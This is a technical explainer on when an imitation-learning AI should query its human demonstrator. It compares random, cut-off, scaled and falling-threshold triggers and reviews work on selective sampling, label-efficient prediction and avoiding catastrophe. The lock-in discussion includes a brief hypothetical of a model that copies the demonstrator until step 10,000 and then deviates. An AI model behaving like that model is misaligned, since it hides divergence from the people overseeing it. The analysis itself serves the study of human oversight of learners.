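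With a cut-off, every query occurs when θ is above c, so it adds at least c² to the sum. The expected number of queries over an endless run is therefore at most S/c², whereas the original rule may keep querying forever at a falling rate. At c = 0.01, however, the cut-off's bound is 10,000·S, and the original rule's bound of T^(2/3)·S^(1/3) stays below that until the run length T reaches 1,000,000·S.

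### What a cut-off guarantees

A cut-off is predictable because the same history always leads to the same decision, so a supervisor can work out in advance which situations will need them. Under the original rule, a steady θ of 0.01 means one interruption per hundred steps on average, at irregular times. Cohen and colleagues describe a system by Hoque and colleagues (2021) that goes further than a plain cut-off by grouping queries together. It starts querying when its estimate of the imitator's error rises above one level and stops only when the estimate falls below a lower one, so the human answers more queries in total but in fewer separate periods. If the score were θ, the inequality would also apply to this trigger, with the lower level in place of c. A design that starts at 0.1 and stops at 0.05 would have a query bound four times that of a plain cut-off at 0.1.

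A cut-off also limits how far the imitator can diverge from the demonstrator on any single step. On queried steps the demonstrator chooses, so there is no divergence. On other steps, if the true model is in the top set, the total variation between imitator and demonstrator is at most θ, which is at most c, and the KL divergence is at most −log(1 − c), or about 0.01005 at c = 0.01.

This gives a much tighter bound on bad events than the original rule does. Scaling up the lowest probabilities can multiply the demonstrator's probability of an action by at most 1/(1 − c), and queried steps leave it unchanged. So if an event over T steps has probability p under the demonstrator, its probability under the imitator is at most p/(1 − c)^T, as long as the true model stays in the top set. This bound, too, is a derivation rather than a published theorem. For 1,000 steps and c = 0.01, the factor is about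 23,000, so a one-in-a-billion event stays below about one in 43,000. At c = 0.001, the factor is only 2.7. For a run of that length, the theorem about bad events under the original rule is informative only for extremely rare events.

The comparison of total divergence gives the same result. The cut-off's KL bound grows by about c per step, while the original rule's bound grows as T^(2/3)·S^(1/3), so the original rule has the smaller bound only once T exceeds S/c³. With the warm start's S of 9.6 × 10⁸ and c = 0.01, an imitator making one decision per second would take about 30 million years to reach that point.

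### Lock-in

A cut-off can stop the imitator from learning anything more. Suppose a technician running a machine pauses at random to inspect it on nine steps in a thousand. One candidate model gives the correct probabilities, 0.991 for continuing and 0.009 for inspecting. Another predicts that the technician always continues. If these two models make up the top set, the lowest probabilities are 0.991 for continuing and 0 for inspecting, so θ is 0.009.

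With a cut-off at 0.01, the imitator does not query. It scales the probability of continuing up to 1, so it never inspects the machine. Without answers the weights do not change, and θ is still 0.009 at step 10,000. This state, called *lock-in*, could end only if the imitator queried in some other situation and the answer gave evidence about the same two models.

In this example, each step contributes 0.00904 to the KL divergence, so the true divergence over 10,000 steps is about 90, which is as large as the bound allows. Each action the imitator took was one the technician might have taken on that step. But over 10,000 steps the technician would have inspected the machine about 90 times, and the probability of their never doing so is about e^(−90), or one in 10³⁹.

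If θ stayed the same, the original random rule would make about 90 queries in 10,000 steps, with a 99% chance of at least one in the first 510. A single answer of "inspect" eliminates the wrong model, but only one answer in 111 is "inspect". The imitator therefore has a 56% chance of eliminating the wrong model within 10,000 steps and needs about 12,000 on average. Until then, it diverges from the technician almost as fast as it would with the cut-off. The advantage of the random rule is that the divergence eventually stops growing, while under the cut-off it rises by another 90 every 10,000 steps.

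Lock-in does less harm when the models disagree about common actions. If one model gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.509, θ is again 0.009, but the actual divergence under the cut-off is only about 0.4 over 10,000 steps. Random queries would also help little, because each answer gives so little evidence about which model is right that the original rule would need about three million steps to reach odds of 100 to 1. A designer who uses a cut-off should worry most about things the demonstrator does rarely but regularly, such as inspections, backups and double-checks.

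### Scaling the query probability down

The scaled rule keeps some chance of a query whenever θ is above zero, so the imitator cannot stop querying for good while it is still uncertain. With λ = 1/8, it queries one eighth as often at any given θ, so it learns more slowly and θ stays high for longer. The inequality bounds the sum of θ³ by 8S instead of S. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the bound on the sum of θ doubles to 2·T^(2/3)·S^(1/3). The number of queries is an eighth of that sum, so the query bound falls to a quarter, while the bound on divergence roughly doubles.

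In general, the query bound changes by a factor of λ^(2/3) and the divergence bound by λ^(−1/3). Setting λ to 0.001 would cut the query bound a hundredfold but make the divergence bound ten times as large. These are ratios between worst-case bounds. In an easy problem like the travel agency, where the imitator needs a fairly fixed number of answers, a smaller λ would mostly delay the same queries.

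The doubling also relies on θ being small. An imitator that queries with probability g and otherwise acts on the scaled-up lowest probabilities can multiply the demonstrator's probability of an action by up to (1 − gθ)/(1 − θ). Under the original rule, this factor is 1 + θ, or 1.9 at θ = 0.9. With λ = 1/8, it is about 9 at the same θ. A scaled rule therefore needs a value of θ above which the imitator always queries.

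### The coin flip on a dangerous step

Querying at random looks like a poor safeguard. If the models disagree on a step where a mistake could be fatal and θ is 0.5, the imitator will act without asking half the time.

Cohen and colleagues designed the original rule so that the imitator acts alone only where it is sure the demonstrator might do the same, rather than tossing a coin and then following its best guess. Suppose a robot at a doorway can wait, go forward or go back. Model 1 gives waiting and going forward a probability of 0.5 each, and model 2 gives waiting and going back 0.5 each. The lowest probability that either model gives is 0.5 for waiting and zero for each of the other actions. The robot therefore waits with probability 0.5 and otherwise asks the demonstrator, so it goes forward or back only if the demonstrator chooses to.

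The designer would lose this protection by using θ only to decide whether to query and otherwise letting the leading model act. With model 1 in the lead, the robot would then go forward on a quarter of such steps. If model 2 were true, the demonstrator would never have gone forward.

This reply only partly answers the objection. It depends on the true model being in the top set. Also, although the robot takes only actions that every model in the set allows, it waits too often. It waits with probability 0.75, counting the queries that the demonstrator answers with "wait", while the demonstrator alone would wait with probability 0.5. If the doorway is in the path of a forklift, the extra waiting is dangerous.

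A designer can combine the two triggers so that the imitator always queries when θ is above c and queries with probability θ otherwise. The imitator then cannot lock in, and no step multiplies the probability of an action by more than 1 + c. Over 1,000 steps at c = 0.01, the probability of any event can rise by a factor of at most about 21,000, slightly less than with the cut-off alone. At any given θ, the imitator queries at least as often as it would with either trigger alone.

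| Trigger | Query probability | Bound on expected queries in T steps | Bound on KL divergence in T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | θ | T^(2/3)·S^(1/3) | T^(2/3)·S^(1/3) |
| Scaled rule, λ = 1/8 | θ/8 | a quarter of the original rule's | about twice the original rule's, if θ is small |
| Cut-off | 1 above c, otherwise 0 | S/c² | about cT |
| Combined | 1 above c, otherwise θ | S/c² + T^(2/3)·S^(1/3) | the smaller of cT and T^(2/3)·S^(1/3) |

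The bounds in the table omit small corrections for the tolerated failure probability δ. At realistic lengths all four query bounds exceed T, so the last column shows the difference that matters in practice.

### When randomness is necessary

All these bounds assume that one candidate model is exactly right. Research on *selective sampling* shows what random queries can achieve without that assumption. In selective sampling, a learner predicts a label for each input in a series and decides whether to ask an expert for the true label. This is easier than imitation because the predictions usually don't affect later inputs, but the learner faces the same choice between a hard cut-off and a random query.

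Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, studied learners that separate two classes with a linear rule. The learner multiplies the features of an input by its current weights and adds them up. The sign of the total p is its prediction, and the size |p|, called the *margin*, serves as a measure of confidence. The learner queries with probability

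b/(b + |p|),

where b is a positive number that the designer chooses. At b = 0.5, the learner is certain to query when the margin is zero, queries half the time when it is 0.5, and one time in ten when it is 4.5. It changes its weights only when an answer shows that its prediction was wrong.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs and labels, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the adversary fixes each example before the coin falls. Let X be the length of the longest input vector, and compare the learner with any fixed linear rule whose weight vector has length U. Choose a margin γ, and let L be the total amount by which the fixed rule falls short of that margin over the sequence. The learner's expected number of mistakes, including those it never finds out about, is at most

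(1 + X²/(2b))·L/γ + U²(2b + X²)²/(8bγ²).

If some rule with U = 1 separates all the examples with a margin of 0.1, then L is zero. With X = 1 and b = 0.5, the bound is 100 mistakes, however long the sequence, which is the same bound as for a learner that asks for every label. The guarantee on queries is much weaker. The expected number of queries is the sum of b/(b + |p|) over all steps, which only restates the query rule. If |p| stays small, the learner may ask for nearly every label.

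The proof depends on querying at random. The standard analysis limits the number of mistakes that the learner observes, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that it still works when each observed mistake counts b + |p| times. With b = 0.5, the learner observes a mistake at a margin of 4.5 only one time in ten, but that mistake then counts ten times as much as one at a margin of zero, which the learner always observes. On average the two effects cancel, so the weighted count of observed mistakes is an unbiased estimate of all mistakes. This requires a known query probability above zero at every step. With a fixed cut-off on the margin, an adversary could keep presenting an input on which the learner is confident and wrong, and the learner would repeat the mistake forever without asking. With random queries, it would ask after ten steps on average at the same b and margin. The same weighting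 lets operators estimate from a few random queries how often an imitator errs when it acts alone, which they need for recalibration.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested the rule on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a separate yes-or-no task for each of the 50 most common topics. They compared it with a learner that queried with equal probability at every step, using seven query rates from 29% to 72%. The margin-based rule classified the stories better at every rate, especially the low ones, so random queries helped more when they were concentrated on uncertain steps. Over a wide range of b, the learner could skip a good part of the labels with almost no loss of accuracy. A version that adjusts b by itself needs no advance knowledge of the data and has a bound of the same form, but it did slightly worse than a fixed b.

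### A deterministic rule without a fixed cut-off

Adversarial inputs alone do not make random queries necessary. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents a deterministic algorithm, SAGE, for inputs chosen by an adversary, under the assumption that the expert's labels follow one of the candidate models.

SAGE fits a model to the expert's past answers by regression. On a new input, it calculates the gap between the two highest label probabilities, which here is the margin. It also finds the *width*, the largest distance between its own prediction and that of any model that still fits the past answers well enough. In the simplest version, where the models predict the probabilities directly, the learner queries if

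margin ≤ 2 × width.

With high probability, the true model is among those that still fit. When the margin is above twice the width, none of these models differs enough from the fitted one to change the most likely label, so the learner can choose that label without asking. It then makes no mistakes on unqueried steps, and random queries have nothing to estimate. A cut-off on θ lacks this property because c is fixed regardless of how much the remaining disagreement matters, whereas SAGE keeps querying until the disagreement is too small to affect the choice.

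The bounds depend on how often the expert is nearly undecided. Let T_ε be the number of steps on which the expert's own margin is at most ε, and let R be the total excess error of the regression method, which is about the logarithm of the number of models if that number is finite. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove

regret ≤ ε·T_ε + R/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R·D/ε²

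for whichever ε gives the best bound. *Regret* is the number of extra mistakes compared with always choosing the expert's most likely label. D is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how long a sequence of inputs can be if each of them can still reveal an error in a model that fitted all the earlier ones. For linear models it is about the number of features, and for a finite list it is at most the number of models minus one.

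Suppose there are 1,000 models and the expert's margin is always above 0.2. Then R is about 7, and the regret is on the order of 35. The number of queries is on the order of 1,700 if D is 10, but 170,000 if D is 999. Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For one class of √T models, any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T in some case. This result also covers random triggers, so querying at random does not avoid the trade-off when each query can eliminate only one wrong model, as in Christiano's example.

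The imitation version, RAVIOLI, applies the same query condition at each of the H steps of an episode. Its regret and query bounds both contain the term H·ΣT_ε, summed over the steps of an episode, because one wrong choice can spoil the rest of the episode. The regret bound also contains (H/ε²)·ΣR, and the query bound contains (H/ε²)·ΣR·D, with the same summation. T_ε counts only undecided moments that would arise from always taking the expert's most likely action. This is realistic for driving, where a human may be confident on their usual roads but not in an emergency that they would never have got into. The environment restarts after each episode, so the result does not extend to an imitator that works without resets.

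In a simulation where a cart balances a pole, the algorithm took longer to reach the best score than DAgger, an imitation method that asks the expert at every step, but it made far fewer queries. For this test, Sekhari and colleagues used a small neural network and only approximated the width. Calculating it exactly is practical only for simple classes such as linear models.

SAGE's measure of success, regret, also differs from divergence. The learner tries to match the expert's most likely action, not the expert's probabilities. In the machine example, both models make continuing by far the most likely action, so SAGE would not query and would never inspect the machine, yet its regret would be zero. If a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time, the margin is zero, so SAGE would query there endlessly, while a trigger based on θ would not. SAGE suits tasks with one right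 answer per situation, but not a designer who wants events to unfold as they would under the demonstrator, because its guarantee is about regret rather than divergence.

### When randomness wastes queries

If the learner can trust its estimate of the probability of a mistake, it has no reason to randomize a single decision about whether to query. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a query has a loss of 0.2, and the learner has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it queries with probability g, its expected loss is 0.2g + 0.3(1 − g). This falls as g increases, so the learner should always query. If the chance of a mistake were 10%, it should never query. Randomizing does no harm only when the chance of a mistake is exactly 20%, because querying and not querying then have the same expected loss.

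*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) makes this argument precise for linear classifiers. The learner may query at random, but the rule that minimizes the objective for the current step is deterministic because that objective is linear in the query probability. The learner queries whenever the margin is below a cut-off that falls over time. With a suitable learning rate, the numbers of queries and mistakes both grow logarithmically with the number of steps.

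The assumptions here keep a falling cut-off from locking in. The inputs are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, and some linear rule labels them all correctly. New inputs keep arriving close to the boundary between the classes, where the learner is unsure, and the answers to its queries improve its predictions everywhere else. The random inputs provide the variety that would otherwise have to come from a coin flip. An imitator that meets the same situation thousands of times, like the one running the machine, cannot rely on its inputs to vary in this way.

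The argument also leaves out the value of an answer for later steps. A learner that minimizes only its current penalty never queries if the penalty for a query is more than half that for a mistake, since guessing between two labels is right half the time. But an early query might prevent enough later mistakes to justify its penalty. Cui and colleagues therefore searched for the best schedule over a whole run. It queried more at the start and did better than both the short-sighted rule and the best constant query probability. However, they searched only among deterministic rules, so the result does not prove that the best schedule contains no randomness.

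They also compared a simple falling cut-off with the random rule b/(b + |p|), in its fixed and self-adjusting forms, on artificial data and on chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia. They counted each query as 0.2 of a mistake. The cut-off had a low combined total of queries and mistakes, and compared well with the random rules on both datasets. This is some evidence against random querying on real data that do not satisfy the Gaussian assumption. However, the results for every rule are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers picked the best of 50 settings for each one after seeing the results. When they set the cut-off from theory, its performance got worse as they gave queries more weight.

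For a neural network with one hidden layer, the best rule for a single step is still deterministic, but it is no longer a cut-off on the network's output. In an example with two hidden units, Cui and colleagues found that the inputs worth querying barely overlapped with those where the output was close to zero. A hard cut-off on the output of such a network could therefore lead to queries mostly on the wrong steps, and a query probability based on the same output would be highest on those same steps.

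## Choosing whether the threshold stays fixed or falls over time

A threshold low enough for a run of 1,000 steps may be too high for a run of a million, because small divergences add up. The designer can keep one threshold throughout, calculate it from the planned length of the run, or lower it as the run goes on. A lower threshold makes the imitator query at smaller disagreements, but the query rate can still fall if the disagreement mass θ shrinks faster than the threshold.

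### Adding up a whole run

Under the inequality for g(θ), a fixed cut-off c leads to at most S/c² expected queries, however long the run, but the bound on divergence grows to about cT after T steps.

A designer who knows T can make the two bounds equal. Solving S/c² = cT gives

c = (S/T)^(1/3),

and both bounds are then S^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The original rule has the same bounds without anyone having to know T. Cohen and colleagues get there in one step from their bound on the sum of θ³. The average of θ over T steps is at most the cube root of the average of θ³, so it is at most (S/T)^(1/3), and multiplying by T gives the result.

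If T is unknown, the designer can lower the cut-off during the run, using c_t = (S/t)^(1/3) at step t. Every query up to step T then occurs at a θ above c_T, the lowest cut-off so far, so the expected number of queries is at most S/c_T² = S^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The divergence is at most about the sum of the c_t, which is at most 1.5·S^(1/3)·T^(2/3) because the terms t^(−1/3) add up to at most 1.5·T^(2/3). Not knowing T therefore makes the divergence bound 50% larger and leaves the query bound unchanged.

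When T is known, a falling threshold has no advantage in these bounds. The query bound depends only on the threshold's lowest value, so the designer may as well use that value from the start.

The table compares the rules for S = 1,000. Realistic values are far larger (the smallest S calculated so far was 9.6 × 10⁸), but a small S makes the differences easy to see. Only the bounds for the original rule are published theorems. The others are derived from the inequality, and their divergence figures use c as the bound per step instead of the exact −log(1 − c), so they are up to a tenth too small.

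| Trigger | Queries, T = 10⁶ | Divergence, T = 10⁶ | Queries, T = 10⁹ | Divergence, T = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, 0.1 | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ |
| Fixed cut-off, 0.01 | no limit below T | 10⁴ | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| Cut-off calculated from T | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| Falling cut-off | 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Original rule | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |

For any fixed cut-off, the query bound times the square of the divergence bound is S·T². The same is true of the original rule and, at small θ, of the scaled rule. Halving the divergence bound therefore quadruples the query bound under all of these rules, and switching between them can lower one bound only by raising the other.

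The formula for the falling cut-off is hard to use because (S/t)^(1/3) is above 1 until step S. In the travel agency example, where S was about 2 × 10⁵⁰, the cut-off would stay above 1 for the entire run, and the imitator would query only when θ was exactly 1. It is more practical to keep the t^(−1/3) decline and choose its scale, κ, by other means. With c_t = κ·t^(−1/3), the query bound is S·T^(2/3)/κ² and the divergence bound is about 1.5·κ·T^(2/3), so both still grow as T^(2/3) for any fixed κ. At κ = 1, the cut-off is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step one million.

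A falling cut-off also ends lock-in, though slowly. In the example where the technician inspects a machine on nine steps in a thousand, θ was stuck at 0.009. With κ = 1, the cut-off falls below 0.009 only after about 1.4 million steps. The imitator then queries at every step until the technician inspects the machine, which takes 111 steps on average. The original rule would eliminate the wrong model after about 12,000 steps on average.

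### Decay from evidence and decay from the clock

Under the original rule, which stays fixed, the query rate falls only because the demonstrator's answers remove disagreement. If the answers don't remove any, the imitator keeps querying. Under a schedule such as "query with probability 1/√t at step t", the rate falls whether or not the imitator has learned anything.

The difference matters most when disagreement appears late. In the earlier example, a harmful model copies the demonstrator until step 10,000. If the true model is in the top set and both models assign probability 1 to their predictions, the original rule always queries at that step, while the schedule 1/√t has a 1% chance of querying.

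The cut-off c_t falls over time, so the imitator queries at smaller and smaller disagreements. This is safer than a schedule that lowers the query probability itself over time, which pushes towards fewer queries.

Even so, a schedule based on time has two advantages. The designer can predict the workload in advance, and the learner still queries now and then when all the models in the top set share a mistake. Research on *label-efficient prediction* studies how few of these queries a learner can manage with.

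### Label-efficient prediction

Helmbold and Panizza proposed this setting, in which a learner chooses in every round which of N experts to follow. An expert can be a person, a program or a fixed rule. The learner then loses between 0 and 1, depending on the outcome, but sees the outcome (the *label*) only if it asks. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert over the whole run. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives upper and lower bounds on the regret that match up to a constant factor.

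*Prediction, Learning and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) describes a method for runs of known length n that asks with the same probability, q = m/n, in every round, so that it requests m labels on average.

1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random, in proportion to the weights.
3. With probability q, it asks for the label.
4. If it has asked, it multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η·loss/q), where η = √(2m·ln N)/n. Otherwise the weights stay as they are.

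Dividing by q compensates for the rounds without a label, just as the weighting of observed mistakes does in selective sampling. The expected regret is at most

n·√(2·ln N/m).

The bound on regret per round depends on the number of labels but not on the length of the run. With two experts, a million rounds and 10,000 labels, the total regret is at most about 11,800. A hundred times as many labels would reduce this bound tenfold.

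No method can do much better, because with two experts and at most m labels, every learner has an expected regret of at least 0.14·n/√m on some sequence of outcomes, which is 1,400 in this example. The proof uses a coin that lands on one side with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√m). After m labels, a learner still has at least a 28% chance of picking the less likely side, and each round in which it does so adds an average of 1/(2√m) to its regret. Changing when the learner asks for labels does not help, since m tosses of such a coin give too little information to identify the more likely side reliably, whichever rounds they come from.

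When the length of the run is unknown, the learner works in epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and restarts the method in each with a new query probability. The number of labels per epoch can grow very slowly. For example, a designer could allow 100 labels in epoch 10, which has 1,024 rounds, and 400 in epoch 20, which has about a million. The query rate then falls from about 10% to 0.04%. For regret per round to go to zero, the total number of labels after n rounds only has to grow faster than log n · log log n. With base-2 logarithms, this product is about 86 at a million rounds and 147 at a billion.

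However, a vanishing average is a weak guarantee, because the total number of extra mistakes keeps growing. With 400 labels in epoch 20, the lower bound allows about 7,300 extra mistakes in that epoch alone.

The lower bound also implies that a learner needs a number of labels proportional to n to keep its regret at the order of √n in the worst case. The learner in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) needs fewer labels in easy cases because it asks often at first and less once the labels show that one expert is better than the others. The query probability then settles near √(8·ln N/n), which for two experts and a million rounds is about 0.24%, or some 2,400 labels after the initial phase. If no expert proves better, the learner keeps asking often enough to maintain the optimal regret.

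An imitator has an advantage over all these learners because its demonstrator answers before anyone acts. It makes no mistakes on queried steps, and the losses it avoids there offset part of its losses elsewhere. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo et al., 2024) proves that with k such queries in T steps, the regret is of order T²·log N/k². For two experts, a million steps and 100,000 queries, the bound is about 140, compared with 3,700 for a learner that sees the labels after acting. With 10,000 queries, the imitator's bound is no longer lower, at about 13,900 compared with 11,800.

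### When mistakes are irreversible

When a single mistake can end the run, it is not enough for regret to grow more slowly than the run's length. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. Regret is then the demonstrator's chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both this regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

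In general that is impossible. They prove that for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means the demonstrator is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many narrow sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and an agent that learns which one learns nothing about the other sections. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving them all is about one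 in 77,000.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator would survive this example if its candidates included every combination of safe actions, but it would query about 10,000 times, once per section. The theorem relies on this link between sections and queries. For any growth rate below T that the designer picks for the number of queries, the number of sections can be made to grow faster than that rate but still more slowly than T. It must grow more slowly than T because narrower sections make each mistake less dangerous. With as many sections as steps, even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least 61%.

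Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid the impossibility result by making two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, such as a class where an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner. The second, *local generalization*, is that if the demonstrator considers an action right for one input, taking it for a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the inputs.

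Their algorithm queries at random with a constant probability p, and uses the answers to reduce the weight of policies that predicted the wrong action. It also queries whenever the current input is unfamiliar. To test this, it samples a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest earlier input for which the demonstrator chose the action that policy now proposes. It queries if the distance to that input exceeds a threshold.

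Both settings depend on T and on n, the number of features that describe an input. The 2024 paper sets p to T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the distance threshold to T^(−2/(2n+1)). The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues sets p to T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the threshold to T^(−1/(n+1)). Ignoring constant factors, the values for a run of a million steps are as follows.

| Features, n | Random query probability, 2024 | Random query probability, 2025 | Distance threshold, 2024 | Distance threshold, 2025 |
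|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance threshold limits how dangerous each one can be. With one feature and the 2025 settings, the number of mistakes is of order T^(1/4), or about 32 in a million steps. Each adds a risk of order T^(−1/2), or 0.001, for a total of about 0.03. A run planned for 10¹² steps would have more mistakes, about 1,000, but a lower total risk of 0.001, because each mistake would add a risk of only one in a million.

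With ten features the result is of little practical use, because the random query probability in the 2025 version falls to 1% only when T reaches 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues concede that when n is large, their bounds are barely better than querying at every step, because the agent needs answers from every part of the space. They expect that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations would help considerably. Their algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

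Both p and the distance threshold stay fixed during a run, but they are lower for longer planned runs. The rate of random queries therefore depends only on the planned length. Queries about unfamiliar inputs become rarer as earlier answers cover more of the input space, but a new kind of input triggers one even on the last day.

This makes an unknown T a more serious problem than in label-efficient prediction. Plaut and colleagues suggest the usual remedy of epochs that double in length. But the distance threshold is still large in the early epochs, and the risk from them stays in the total however careful the agent later becomes. With one feature, the risk in an epoch of length T is of order T^(−1/4), and over a doubling series these risks add up to about 6.3 times the risk in the first epoch. (This sum is derived here from their bound.) If the first epoch lasts a million steps, the total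 is about 0.2, compared with 0.03 for a run that ends after that epoch. Designers do better to plan for the longest run they can imagine and accept the extra queries.

The 2025 paper also answers the earlier paper's open question of whether an agent can earn nearly as much reward as the demonstrator when some actions permanently close off good states. An irreversible mistake can cost the agent the reward of every later step, so a total risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)) can become a loss of order T·T^(−1/(2n+2)), or T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which still grows more slowly than T. For one feature and a million steps, the loss is about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum reward. Earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy in 2019, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could ask about every state in a long enough run.

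### A demonstrator who changes

All the guarantees that let the query rate go to zero assume that the demonstrator's past behavior remains a guide to its future behavior. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume the demonstrator's policy is fixed. Cohen and colleagues allow policies that depend on the whole history, so their demonstrator can change habits, but one of the candidate models must describe the change exactly.

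If the demonstrator changes their mind and nothing else in the environment reveals it, the imitator sees the same things until its next query as it would have without the change. It therefore acts the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. The wait for that query gets longer as the query probability falls. With a query probability of 1/√t at step t, the wait is about 100 steps after a change at step 10,000 and about 1,000 steps after a change at step one million. With 1/t, there is a 50% chance that the imitator does not query again until the run has doubled in length. With 1/t², it will most likely never query again.

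Letting the query probability θ fall as evidence accumulates does not solve the problem of behaviour that changes over time. If none of the candidate models includes the change, the models in the top set may all agree on the old behaviour, which keeps θ at zero. A distance threshold fails in a similar way, because the inputs still look familiar and the agent relies on outdated answers.

The designer could add a model for every possible moment of change, each predicting the old behaviour before it and the new behaviour after it. But this recreates Christiano's example, in which a different model deviates at every decision. If α is small enough to keep all these models in the top set, the imitator has to query at every step until it sees the change. With T possible moments, at least one of the models has a prior weight of 1/T or less. If that model is the true one and α = δw, then S is at least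 24·|A|·T⁴/δ³. This is always greater than T, so the limited-querying theorem doesn't rule out querying at every step.

A learner with low regret can still make many mistakes, because label-efficient prediction compares the learner with the best single expert. If the right action switches halfway through the run, an expert that always recommends one of the two actions is wrong half the time, and a learner with zero regret may be wrong just as often.

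If the demonstrator keeps changing, the query rate must stay above zero. Suppose the demonstrator changes once every 10,000 steps on average, and a single answer reveals the change. An imitator that queries at random on 1% of steps then imitates outdated behaviour for about 100 steps after each change, or about 1% of the time. Querying half as often doubles that share. At any constant query rate, both the queries and the outdated actions grow in proportion to the number of steps, T.

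## Setting the threshold from a query budget or the cost of a mistake

The theoretical bounds on the number of queries usually exceed the length of the run, so a designer cannot use them to predict how much of the demonstrator's time a threshold will take up. In practice, designers tend to set the threshold either by comparing the cost of a query with the cost of a mistake, or by deciding how many queries the demonstrator can answer and deriving the threshold from that number.

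### The cost rule

The comparison of losses in the earlier example, where a query cost 0.2 and a mistake 1, also works in minutes. If a query takes one minute of the demonstrator's time and a mistake takes 100 minutes to put right, the imitator should query when its chance of a mistake is above 1%. In general,

cut-off = cost of a query / cost of a mistake.

The rule assumes that the demonstrator is always right. If the demonstrator would also make the mistake 0.5% of the time, a query reduces the chance of a mistake only by the difference between the imitator's error rate and the demonstrator's, so the cut-off rises to 1.5%.

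When some mistakes are worse than others, the designer has to multiply the loss from each by its probability and add up the results. A 0.5% chance of losing 10 minutes is an expected loss of 0.05 minutes, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million minutes is an expected loss of a full minute. The sum, 1.05 minutes, justifies a query, even though the total chance of a mistake is well below 1%.

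The disagreement mass θ can be used in place of the probability of a mistake, although the two are not the same. If the true model is in the top set, acting alone adds an expected cost of at most θ times the cost of the worst mistake. With a cut-off of 1% on θ, the imitator therefore never acts alone on a step where the expected cost of doing so exceeds the cost of a query. It will make some unnecessary queries, such as when the models disagree about two equally harmless actions. Other uncertainty scores have no such link to mistakes unless someone has checked them against real errors.

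### Later decisions and unlimited losses

An answer can also improve later decisions. Suppose the same situation will come up 50 times, and there is a 0.1% chance that the imitator has learned the wrong action for it and would repeat the mistake every time. If it acts alone, the expected loss is 0.1 minutes per occasion, or 5 minutes in total, whereas one query takes a minute and covers all 50. The cut-off for the first occasion is therefore 0.02% instead of 1%. In a run of known length, the cut-off then rises to 1% by the last occasion, when the answer has no later use. A designer who wants to limit accumulated divergence in a run of unknown length instead lowers the cut-off as the run goes on.

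The second correction concerns mistakes whose cost has no upper limit. As the cost of a mistake grows, the cut-off approaches zero, so the imitator has to query whenever there is any chance of a mistake. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too costly, which is false where harm is irreparable.

A designer in this position can limit the change in probabilities instead of estimating the loss from a mistake. As derived earlier, a cut-off c on θ multiplies the probability of any event over T steps by at most 1/(1 − c)^T. With c = 1/T, that factor is about 2.7 for any long run. The expected loss over the run is then at most about 2.7 times the demonstrator's, even if the loss from a mistake has no upper limit. This holds only while the true model stays in the top set. If losses are unlimited, even a small chance that the true model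 drops out can outweigh everything else in the expected loss.

### What a query really costs

A query usually costs more than one minute. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) count the interruption, the time to answer and the delay to the task separately. If the human has a one-in-ten chance of being available in any given minute, the imitator waits about ten minutes on average. If a minute of delay counts as much as a minute of the human's time, the query costs 11 minutes and the cut-off rises from 1% to 11%.

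Waiting wastes less time if the imitator has something else to do. Wang and colleagues analyse a model in which an agent lacks a fact that it can either look for in old records or get from a human. If the agent also has one unit of unrelated work, it can be best to ask first and work while waiting, even when it should search first without that work. In one example, this raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that queries more often is therefore not necessarily a worse design.

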